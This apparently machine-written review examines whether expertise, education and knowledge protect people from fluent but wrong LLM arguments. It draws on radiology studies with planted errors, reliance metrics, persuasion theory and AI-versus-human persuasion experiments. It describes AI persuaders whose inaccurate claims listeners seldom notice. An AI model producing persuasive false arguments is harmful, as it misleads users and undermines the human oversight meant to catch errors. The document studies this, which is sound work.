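# Domain expertise and education as protection against persuasive but wrong AI arguments

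## What counts as expertise, and what counts as resisting a wrong argument

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluent arguments for false conclusions as well as true ones. The usual safeguard is a person who checks the output. A doctor reads the suggested diagnosis before acting on it, a lawyer checks the draft, and a voter who follows politics may notice what the chatbot left out. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. These rules are based on the assumption that people who know enough will catch the errors. Experiments on doctors, voters, consultants and judges of staged debates now provide evidence on that assumption, and their results depend a good deal on how the researchers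 defined knowing enough and catching an error.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients, each from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. For each patient, one group of 23 radiologists also read a step-by-step argument by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that can process images. The arguments averaged about 190 words and ended in a diagnosis. For four of the patients, both the diagnosis and the reasoning that led to it were wrong, and the researchers left these errors in. When radiologists read one of these wrong arguments, they gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30 percent of the time.

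The radiologists rejected the false diagnosis in the other 70 percent of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show that their training protected them. A radiologist might reject a false diagnosis because of knowledge of the disease, a general distrust of AI, or a habit of sticking with a first reading. An economist with no medical training might also have rejected 70 percent of the false diagnoses, simply by rejecting most of the AI's diagnoses.

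### Four kinds of knowledge

Domain expertise is knowledge and skill, gained through training and practice, in the field an argument is about. General education is schooling of any kind. Knowledge of the issue is familiarity with the specific matter in dispute, such as a tax bill or a vaccine, which people can get from newspapers without any training. Knowledge of how AI works includes knowing that language models sometimes invent facts and references. People often have some of these and lack the others. An oncologist reading a chatbot's case for a flat tax, for example, has a long education but no domain expertise in tax.

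Researchers mostly measure domain expertise by years of experience. Spitzer and colleagues divided their radiologists at 12 years in the field. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of middle-ear infections, grouped participants into medical students and doctors with up to 5, 6 to 10, or at least 11 years of clinical work. Other researchers use rank, as in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, which compared professors with senior and junior residents. A licence or specialist certificate can also serve as the measure.

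Years of experience and job titles are imperfect guides to skill because they measure exposure. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured skill more directly in five of the ten datasets they pooled, ranking people by their accuracy on the task without AI and dividing the ranking into thirds. This measures skill at the task the AI advises on, but it works only where people have first done the task alone. Expertise can also be narrow. A neuroradiologist is only partly an expert on abdominal scans, so Spitzer and colleagues ran a separate analysis that scored specialists only on cases from their own subspecialty.

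General education is easy to record but is a weak measure of expertise. In a widely used experiment on AI advice, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, recorded each participant's highest qualification, so a master's degree in chemistry counted the same as one in literature. To measure knowledge of a particular issue, researchers usually give a short quiz or ask people to rate themselves. A quiz tests only a few facts, and a self-rating mixes knowledge with confidence. That mixture is a problem here because confident people may reject advice simply because they are confident.

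The measures of AI knowledge vary most. Spitzer and colleagues counted radiologists as advanced if they called their own IT skills "very good", and 56 did. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Comfort with computers differs from formal instruction in the weaknesses of LLMs, and a doctor can't use either to tell which suggestion is wrong. Knowing that a model makes mistakes is a reason to doubt all of its output about equally. Domain expertise could in principle help more, because someone who knows the disease can check the argument against facts that did not come from the model.

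### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

In this literature, wrong advice is an AI answer, recommendation or argument whose conclusion is false by the study's own standard. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Because the standard applies only to the conclusion, advice can count as right even when its reasoning is bad. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists in the step-by-step group gave GPT-4's correct diagnosis 94.0 percent of the time when its explanation contained errors, and 90.8 percent of the time when the explanation was sound. The correct diagnoses that followed faulty explanations count as successes, and they are good for the patient, but they are less reassuring as evidence that the radiologists noticed the errors.

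Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the evidence against it. The idea comes from aviation and healthcare, where people relied on automated aids long before LLMs. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithms in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of mistake. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both. Correct software alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent compared with no software, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6 percent. When the software failed to flag a real error, participants missed 28.7 percent more errors than people working without it.

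An alert of this kind gives no reasons, but an LLM does, and *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* points out that a fluent explanation can make an answer more credible even when the reasoning is weak. Someone may therefore read an AI argument slowly, weigh it against the evidence and still accept a false conclusion because the argument is persuasive. This is overreliance without automation bias, and the difference matters when choosing a remedy. A reminder to pay attention may help a tired doctor who clicks "accept", but it would help less if the doctor had paid attention and found the argument convincing.

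Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures to separate the AI's influence from errors people would have made anyway. Both require a person to answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

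RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) explains that automation bias would appear as a high RAIR with an RSR near zero, since someone who always defers to the AI accepts its bad advice as well as its good advice.

Schemmer and colleagues exclude every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's advice. If a doctor suspects pneumonia, the AI suggests it too, and the final diagnosis is pneumonia, we can't tell whether the doctor relied on the AI or on their own judgment. They also give an ethical reason for asking for the first answer, because talking a doctor out of a correct diagnosis is worse than failing to correct a mistaken one.

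Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' counting method, ten used an older one based only on the advice and the final answer, and two used a third. The two main methods differ when the person and the AI independently make the same mistake.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Older count | Schemmer and colleagues |
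|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Raises RAIR |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Lowers RAIR |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Raises RSR |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Lowers RSR |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | No effect on either |

On hard cases, the last row can include many people. Spitzer and colleagues asked radiologists for only one diagnosis, after the AI's argument, so their 30 percent figure includes any who would have reached the same false diagnosis without help.

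### Two reviewers who reject the same errors

The share of wrong advice that people reject can be badly misleading by itself, though it is the figure people tend to quote in safety arguments. For example, two reviewers, A and B, might each receive 100 AI recommendations, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. A accepts 90 percent of the right advice and 30 percent of the wrong advice, while B accepts 30 percent of both. Both reject 14 of the 20 errors, or 70 percent, so they would look equal in a report that listed only caught errors.

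However, A's rejections are much more informative than B's. A rejects 22 recommendations, of which 14 (64 percent) are wrong. B rejects 70, of which the same 14 (20 percent) are wrong. Since 20 percent of all the advice is wrong, B's rejections are no more accurate than random ones and give no information about which advice is wrong. A shows selective resistance, meaning that A rejects wrong advice more often than right advice, whereas B's resistance is indiscriminate.

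Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise, puts a number on the difference. Langer and colleagues proposed it as a way to study human oversight of AI, and Berger and colleagues applied it to advice-taking. The measure of discrimination is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(acceptance of right advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice)

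The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 30 percent becomes −0.52. For A, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.52), or about 1.8. For B, it is −0.52 − (−0.52), or 0.

A companion measure, the response bias c, measures how willing someone is to accept advice regardless of its quality. It is minus the average of the two z values, so a positive c means a leaning towards rejection. A scores about −0.4 and B about +0.5. d′ and c can change independently, which matters for training and warnings. Suppose someone warns A about AI errors, and A then accepts only 60 percent of the right advice and 6 percent of the wrong. A now rejects 94 percent of errors, up from 70, but also rejects 24 more pieces of right advice. A's d′ is still about 1.8, so the warning made A stricter but no better at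 telling right advice from wrong.

Real people can look much like B. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 online participants to spot fake hotel reviews, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the chosen reviews. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had an RSR of 72 percent, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice and rely on themselves. The RAIR result is evidence against that reading. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 29.6 percent of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 28.1 percent of cases where it was wrong and they were right, which gives a d′ of about 0.04. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their first answers about seven times in ten, whether it was right or wrong. They had little to go on, since they scored only 55.5 percent unaided on a two-way choice.

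The pooled data of Berger and colleagues are somewhat better, covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, from dermatologists to online workers judging beer reviews. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right, and gave up a correct answer 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. That gives a d′ of roughly 0.4, with a marked lean towards rejection. The radiologists who read GPT-4's arguments are near reviewer A, with a d′ of 1.8 or a little higher, but this overstates how well they told good advice from bad. Without their first answers, every correct diagnosis they would have made alone is counted as a result of the AI's advice.

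Rejecting all of an AI's arguments can still be sensible in some settings. Berger and colleagues show with their model that the best response bias depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. When they are about equally accurate, a neutral stance works best. If the AI is more accurate, it is better to accept more of its advice, and if it is less accurate, general scepticism is sensible. Someone using a chatbot set up to mislead them does well to reject everything it produces, which takes no expertise, but this strategy gives them no way to benefit from an AI that is usually right.

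The measure also depends on somebody knowing the right answer, which is usually possible for a diagnosis but often not for an argument about immigration policy. When it isn't possible, researchers tend to measure how far people's opinions move. If well-informed people's opinions move less, the size of the shift doesn't show whether they are resisting only wrong arguments or all arguments.

### What a test of protection needs

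To show that expertise protects against wrong AI advice, a study has to find that experts tell right advice from wrong better than laypeople do. It needs a lay comparison group, a mix of right and wrong advice, and a baseline of how people perform without AI.

Clinical studies commonly compare experts with students or less experienced clinicians instead of laypeople. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, used students as the comparison group. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the gullet, used less experienced endoscopists. These designs can show whether more training protects people better than less training does. But even if a study found no difference, both groups might still be better protected than laypeople, since even a student radiographer knows far more about X-rays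 than a patient does.

The two reviewers show why both right and wrong advice are needed, and the comparison of ear specialists by rank shows how easy it is to draw the wrong conclusion without separating them. When the AI contradicted their first diagnosis, professors accepted its recommendation in 65.8 percent of cases, senior residents in 84.0 percent and junior residents in 79.7 percent. Because these percentages combine right and wrong recommendations, the professors' lower rate could equally reflect seasoned judgement or discounting, which means giving advice less weight than one's own first opinion. Across all ranks, clinicians who rejected the AI's recommendation reached the correct diagnosis only 31.7 percent of the time.

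The study of middle-ear infections shows why a baseline without AI matters. Its fictitious AI gave correct diagnoses for 18 images and incorrect ones for three, and participants did worse on the three. But the same doctors and students had also done worse on those three images before they had any AI support, because the images were harder. Bad advice could account only for the amount by which the gap then widened. Without the baseline, the whole gap would have looked like the effect of bad advice. The experiment on physicians with AI training had no such baseline, since both of its groups worked with an LLM, one with errors planted in its recommendations and one without. It can show that wrong advice led to worse diagnoses than right advice did, but not whether the physicians would have done better with no advice.

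A study can get a baseline in two ways. A separate control group without AI does not affect how the other participants behave, but it yields only group averages, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated. Asking every participant for an answer before showing them the AI's makes both measures possible, but may change the behaviour being measured. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Experiments that require a first answer may therefore make people look more independent than they are at work, where the AI's output is often already on the screen.

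Few studies have all three features. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, so baselines are common. But 20 of the 22 also relied on lay people or online crowd workers, and in nearly half the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. The review drew mainly on research in human-computer interaction and left out most clinical work, which tests trained participants but no lay people. Spitzer and colleagues, for instance, included right and wrong advice and an unaided control group, but every participant was a radiologist.

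Part of the reason is probably practical. RSR counts only cases in which a person answered correctly before seeing wrong AI advice, and a lay person asked to name a disease from a CT scan will rarely be right. The few cases that count for lay people will mostly be easy, while the radiologists' cases will include hard ones, so the two scores would describe different sets of patients even if a study included both groups.

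## Why knowledge might protect people from wrong arguments, and why it might not

Few experiments can show directly whether expertise protects people, so interpretations of the partial evidence depend on the theory people start from. Psychologists and political scientists have studied knowledge and persuasion since the 1960s. Some expect well-informed people to recognise bad arguments, while others expect them to reject whatever they dislike, true or false, and to do it more skilfully than everyone else. Most of the experiments behind these theories used students or survey respondents, so they concern political knowledge or knowledge of an issue more than domain expertise.

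### Knowledge as a source of counter-arguments

The best-known argument that knowledge protects people comes from the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in full in 1986. Elaboration means thinking about what a message claims, by comparing it with what one already knows and looking for gaps. People who elaborate take the "central route", where changing their minds depends largely on the quality of the arguments, while people who don't take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments. Elaboration requires motivation and ability, and ability depends partly on knowledge. A reader who knows nothing about tariffs can care a great deal about an argument for them and still have nothing to check it against.

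Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the role of motivation in 1981. They gave undergraduates a proposal for a compulsory exam in their main subject. Some students heard that the exam might start the following year, and others that it was ten years off. The quality of the arguments made more difference to students who might have to sit the exam, while the prestige of the source made more difference to those who would not.

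*Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) compared people by how much they could recall about an issue. Long messages persuaded people who could recall little more than short ones did, perhaps because they took length as a sign of a good case. People who could recall a lot responded more to the quality of the arguments, and people who could recall a moderate amount behaved similarly. If this holds more widely, a modest amount of knowledge may give much of the benefit. It also suggests that people who know little are at particular risk, since an LLM can easily make an argument longer.

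In this account, knowledge protects people by giving them counterarguments. *Competence, counterarguing, and attitude change* (1969) had already proposed that more competent people change their minds less because they counter-argue more, and that differences in how well people take in a message are unlikely to explain this.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division into two routes. They treat a speaker's credentials and the content of an argument as two kinds of evidence that people weigh in the same way. They argue that the two seemed to work differently in earlier experiments because the credentials were short and easy to read while the arguments were long and hard. If they are right, an expert who dismisses an argument because its source is unreliable may be reasoning just as well as one who finds the flaw.

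Petty and Cacioppo's definition of a strong argument poses a more serious problem for the idea that knowledge protects people. They counted an argument as strong if test readers who thought about it carefully had mostly favourable thoughts, whether or not its conclusion was true. A well-written case for a false conclusion can therefore be strong in this sense, and careful reading then makes it more persuasive unless the reader knows something that contradicts it.

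People can also use what they know to argue against true conclusions. Michael Biek, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied this in 1996, using the term "working knowledge" for what a person can recall about an issue. They found that knowledgeable people with strong feelings about the issue judged messages one-sidedly, while equally knowledgeable people with weaker feelings were more even-handed.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

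Knowledge can also make people easier to persuade, because people have to take in a message before it can change their minds. In 1968 the psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into two steps. A person first has to receive the message, which means noticing and understanding it, and then has to yield to it. More intelligent people are better at receiving messages but less inclined to yield, so McGuire expected people of middling intelligence to change their minds most often.

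The political scientist John Zaller applied the idea to public opinion in a 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In Zaller's version, people receive political messages, accept or reject them, and later answer survey questions by averaging whatever accepted ideas come to mind. The part that matters for persuasion is a simple product:

chance of changing opinion = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

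The table below uses invented numbers for a message that goes against people's existing views.

| Political knowledge | Receives the message | Accepts it once received | Changes opinion | Changes opinion if everyone receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| High | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

When a persuasive message arrives through the news, the least informed people mostly miss it and the best informed mostly reject it, and these two groups change their minds about equally often. People in between hear enough to be affected but know too little to resist, so they change their minds about twice as often.

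The last column sets reception to 1, which is roughly the situation in a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot. The curve now falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.20, and the least informed people change from the safest group to the most exposed. Researchers have since been able to test this prediction with AI persuaders. Setting reception to 1 is a simplification, because reception includes understanding. A lay person may read every word of an argument about drug interactions and understand very little of it, but a chatbot can keep rephrasing the argument until the person follows it.

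Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to two opposing streams of messages. A well-informed person is more likely to have received both, and so to have heard the reply to an argument before hearing the argument itself. Someone talking to a single persuader receives only one stream and has to remember the other side's case.

Zaller's model suggests that knowledge may protect people, at least in conversation, but acceptance in the model depends on whether a message fits a person's politics, not directly on whether it is true. According to the resistance axiom in *Zaller's RAS Model*, a summary of the axioms in the 1992 book, people resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions only if they know enough to see the conflict. A voter who opposes government spending may accept an argument for a new programme because they don't realise what it would cost.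 A better-informed voter with the same politics would notice the cost and object. But both might accept a false argument for cutting spending, because it fits their politics.

Suppose people find the message congenial, and those who receive it have a 0.90 chance of accepting it at every level of knowledge. By the same arithmetic, the chance of taking up the message is 0.18 for the least informed, 0.54 for the middle group and about 0.86 for the best informed, so the best informed are now the most likely to take up a false claim. If everyone receives the message, the chance is 0.90 for all three groups, and knowledge makes no difference.

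Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a retrospective on the book, adds survey evidence that well-informed people often go along with their own side. In 2008, registered American voters answered 12 political knowledge questions and gave their views on eight issues, including taxes, the Iraq war and abortion. The best-informed Democrats and Republicans disagreed most. In the top quarter for political knowledge, 84 percent of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27 percent of the rest. Zaller sees no obvious logic connecting these issues and suspects that people adopt their party's positions as a package.

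Citing the elaboration likelihood model, the political scientist Cindy Kam objected that engaged citizens can argue back against messages they disagree with. Zaller accepts that they can but doubts that they often do in politics. He acknowledges that the survey doesn't settle this, because well-informed people with similar values might also reach similar conclusions independently.

The model's flexibility is also a weakness. Depending on the values chosen for reception and acceptance, persuasion can rise with knowledge, fall with it, or peak in the middle, so researchers can fit the model to any of these patterns after finding it. The model makes a firm prediction only when researchers have measured reception separately or have good reason to think it is high for everyone, as in a direct conversation.

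### The sophistication effect

Knowledge might instead make people's reasoning more biased. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, called this the sophistication effect. They expected politically knowledgeable people to be more biased because such people have more facts and arguments to use against claims they dislike.

Two experiments, with 126 and 136 students from introductory political science courses, compared how students with more and less political knowledge judged arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Knowledge was measured with a 17-question quiz, and most of the comparisons were between the top and bottom thirds. Students rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side, after being told to put their feelings aside and be as objective as possible. The most knowledgeable students consistently rated arguments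 for their own side as stronger. The least knowledgeable showed little or no such bias, except on gun control in the first experiment, where both groups were biased.

Knowledgeable students and those with strong views also spent about 4 to 7 seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with. In the second experiment, students wrote down their thoughts, and those about unwelcome arguments were almost all critical. Knowledgeable students wrote more of them. In the elaboration likelihood model, this kind of counter-arguing is a defence, but here students directed it mainly at arguments they disagreed with.

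In a separate task, students chose which arguments to read from a grid of 16, each labeled with its source. Knowledgeable students chose sources on their own side 70 to 75 percent of the time. Those who opposed gun control opened an average of six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from groups on the other side.

Taber and Lodge then checked whether reading a balanced set of arguments had made students' views more extreme. They predicted each student's final attitude from the initial one, so a slope above 1 meant movement away from the middle. After students rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.27 for the most knowledgeable third and 1.20 for the least knowledgeable third. Both shifts were significant, and the difference between the groups was small. The difference was larger on gun control, where the slope was 1.15 for the most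 knowledgeable third and 0.76 for the least knowledgeable.

None of the arguments in these experiments was right or wrong by any agreed standard, so the results can't show whether knowledge helped students reject false ones. A student who criticized an opposing argument may have been biased or may have found real faults in it. Taber and Lodge see some merit in the kinder interpretation, since an attitude that someone has thought about for years can deserve more trust than a new claim from a political opponent.

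### Numeracy and the gun-control table

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a table of invented results and asked what it showed, a question with a correct answer. The table was about a skin cream for some participants and a ban on carrying concealed handguns for others. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives a typical set of numbers for the gun version, shown here with percentages added.

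| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control than of those without it, so the table is evidence for gun control. But two common shortcuts give the opposite answer. One is to read only the top row, which shows that crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. The other is to read only the first column, which shows that crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and 107 without it. For half the participants, Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer without changing the numbers.

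Most participants (59 percent) got the task wrong. Numeracy here means skill with numbers and a habit of using them carefully. On the skin-cream tables, more numerate people did better whichever answer was correct, and about 75 percent of those in the top tenth for numeracy answered correctly. On the gun tables, only 57 percent of the top tenth did. Highly numerate participants were 45 percentage points more likely to read the gun tables correctly when the right answer suited their politics, compared with 25 points for less numerate participants.

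Kahan and colleagues explain the wider gap by when people check their first answer. The shortcut gives a quick answer, and even a numerate person may stop there if they like it. If they don't like it, the numerate person looks again and finds the correct comparison, while a less numerate person often can't. On this explanation, numeracy doesn't make people worse at recognising an unwelcome truth, but it helps them little because they don't use it. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* argues that people have a motive to reason or to stop, but that no motivated reasoning takes place. On either account, capable readers could miss the flaw in a false AI argument because they like the conclusion and never check the argument.

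The result became famous, but later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce it. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand counted one success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. The successful study, *I’ll See It When I Believe It* (Nurse and Grant, 2019), tested Australians with data about climate change. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) is among the studies with mixed results.

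Kahan and Peters had blamed the failures on small samples that didn't represent the American public. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. They used the original numbers and covered five issues, including gun control, taxation and illegal immigration. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But greater numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, having an answer that suited their politics raised accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate half and by only 2 points among the more numerate half. This was the opposite of the original finding, although the difference was not statistically significant.

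*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that more numerate participants were better at distinguishing between the results of two fictitious climate studies. It was unclear whether numeracy affected their bias towards their own views.

Such studies are also hard to interpret when they do find an effect. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, point out that the designs often mix up political identity with what people already believe about the facts. A Democrat who has read several studies linking gun control to lower crime has a reason other than party loyalty to doubt one surprising table. Someone who knows more may have more such reasons. When Stagnaro and colleagues measured these earlier beliefs separately, both beliefs and political identity affected accuracy,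 but neither effect varied with numeracy.

The evidence that numeracy increases bias is therefore weak, but there is considerably better evidence that people of all abilities favour answers that suit their views. The failed replications don't directly refute Taber and Lodge, who measured political knowledge and asked people to judge arguments instead of tables. Someone who is good with numbers may know little about gun policy, or vice versa. Still, the most direct test that had a correct answer suggests that ability helps people on both sides of a political issue.

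### Feeling like an expert

An expert's confidence can have effects separate from those of knowledge. In 2015 Victor Ottati and colleagues argued that people expect experts to hold firm opinions, so someone who feels like an expert also feels entitled to be closed-minded. They called this the earned dogmatism effect. In some of their experiments, they gave participants easy or difficult questions to make them feel more or less expert. Those who felt more expert then described themselves as less open to other views.

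People were randomly assigned the easy questions, so the groups didn't differ in what they knew, and the experiments could separate the effect of feeling like an expert from the effect of being one. But when Robert Calin-Jageman repeated the experiments in 2018, the effect appeared with only some of the methods for making people feel like experts. The experiments also relied on people's reports of their own open-mindedness, which may not match how they treat an argument about a patient or a contract.

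Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil found a different kind of overconfidence in 2016. They asked people to rate how well they could explain various topics, write out full explanations, and then rate themselves again. A lower second rating meant that a person had overestimated their understanding. People with more education judged themselves fairly accurately on everyday topics but overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject. Fisher and Keil concluded that people had forgotten much of the detail without noticing.

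Forgetting details could affect how an expert judges an AI's argument. A doctor may remember that two drugs interact but have forgotten how, and may accept a faulty explanation because it sounds like something they once learned. The same doctor may reject a correct explanation because it differs from a half-remembered one. Practising specialists may do better than Fisher and Keil's participants because they use their knowledge regularly and are less likely to forget it.

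### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts often sense that something is wrong before they can say why. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make quick decisions, asked in a 2009 paper when such intuitions deserve trust. Despite their different starting points, they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that certain signs reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

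Both conditions, reliable signs and prompt feedback, hold for nurses in neonatal intensive care. Some of them can recognise a serious infection in a premature baby before blood tests confirm it, because they see many babies and soon learn which ones were ill. Both conditions largely fail for people who forecast political events years ahead, because the events depend on too many things for reliable signs to exist and the outcomes come too late for forecasters to learn much from them. Experience in such a field can still make a forecaster more confident, and Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

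Feedback can also mislead even when it is prompt. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the disease that confirmed the predictions.

Their conditions apply to particular tasks, and a professional may meet them for one part of a job and not another. A radiologist who regularly learns what surgeons found has good reason to trust a first impression of a scan, but not necessarily a first impression of an AI's argument about the scan. A human colleague's hesitant tone can signal doubt, but an LLM may write just as fluently when it is wrong. The radiologist would need feedback on the AI's errors to learn which signs to look for, and a new version of the model might make different errors.

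The conditions concern quick recognition, but experts don't have to rely on it. They can look up a reference, repeat a calculation or ask for another scan. Even in a field with poor feedback, an expert can reject a false argument by checking it step by step. The limit on intuition matters most when time is short, or when the expert would check the argument only if it first seemed suspicious.

### What each account predicts

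The theories lead to different expectations when an AI presents a fluent argument for a false conclusion:

- On the elaboration likelihood model, people who know relevant facts and care about the answer should resist selectively, giving a higher d′. If nothing they know exposes the flaw, careful reading may make the argument more persuasive.
- On McGuire and Zaller's model, acceptance in a one-to-one conversation should fall steadily as knowledge rises, provided the conclusion goes against the person's views. Knowledge should help little if the conclusion is congenial.
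- On the sophistication effect, knowledgeable people should be especially good at rejecting false conclusions they dislike and especially prone to accepting false ones they like. An average over both could look like no effect at all.
- If feeling expert makes people closed-minded, experts should reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Their response bias c would rise without any gain in d′.
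- On Kahneman and Klein's conditions, experts' first impressions should separate right from wrong advice in fields with regular patterns and prompt feedback. Elsewhere, experienced people may be more confident without being any better at it.

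## Education, political knowledge and self-rated knowledge in AI persuasion experiments

The receive-and-accept model predicts that, in a one-to-one conversation, the best-informed people will be the hardest to persuade of something that contradicts their views. Researchers have run tens of thousands of conversations in which a chatbot tries to change someone's opinion, and some studies have compared better-informed participants with less-informed ones. The participants were members of the public who joined online and mostly discussed politics. The comparisons therefore concern education, political knowledge, knowledge of an issue and familiarity with AI, not domain expertise.

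### The AI's lead over human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Three of its four studies were about political opinions. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some talked to an AI, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade them by providing information. Others talked to a human persuader, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

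The AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control chat did. Ordinary online workers managed 4.7 points and professional canvassers 6.9. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, managed 8.3, although they had chosen the positions they expected to argue best and researched them in advance.

The researchers then tested whether 14 characteristics of the listener changed the AI's lead over the human persuaders. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, two did: the listener's initial opinion and their knowledge of the issue, measured before the conversation. The lead was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for people at the 75th, who had less room to increase their agreement. It was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more.

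Both figures are the AI's leads over human persuaders, so the 1.6-point difference between them does not mean that knowledge reduced the AI's influence by that amount. The AI's total effect on a group is the human persuaders' effect on that group plus the lead. The table below combines the real leads with two invented sets of human effects.

| Invented case | Knowledge of the issue | Human persuaders' effect | AI's lead | AI's total effect |
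|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge protects against everyone | Lower | 9.0 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| | Higher | 5.0 | 5.4 | 10.4 |
| Knowledge does not protect against AI | Lower | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| | Higher | 8.6 | 5.4 | 14.0 |

In the first case, the AI changes better-informed people's views much less than other people's. In the second, it changes both groups' views equally, and its lead over human persuaders shrinks only because the humans do better with informed listeners. We can't tell from the leads alone which case is closer to the truth.

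Message length is one reason to take the second case seriously. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. If length sways people who know little, as it did in the 1985 experiment by Wood and colleagues, the AI's longer replies would have given it an extra advantage with them. Better-informed people may also have started with different opinions, in which case the two differences overlap.

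Among people who knew more about the issue, the AI still beat human persuaders by 5.4 points, so being better informed did not cancel the AI's advantage.

### Whether listeners noticed false claims

Most of these experiments can't show whether people rejected wrong arguments, because questions such as how high a tax should be have no agreed right answer. The factual claims in an argument can still be checked, however. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract the claims from each conversation and check them against web searches. They also asked participants how much they felt their partner had "lied or made things up".

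People's suspicions were almost unrelated to the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Inaccuracy accounted for only about a quarter of one percent of the variation in suspicion. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and both kinds had about the same association with persuasion.

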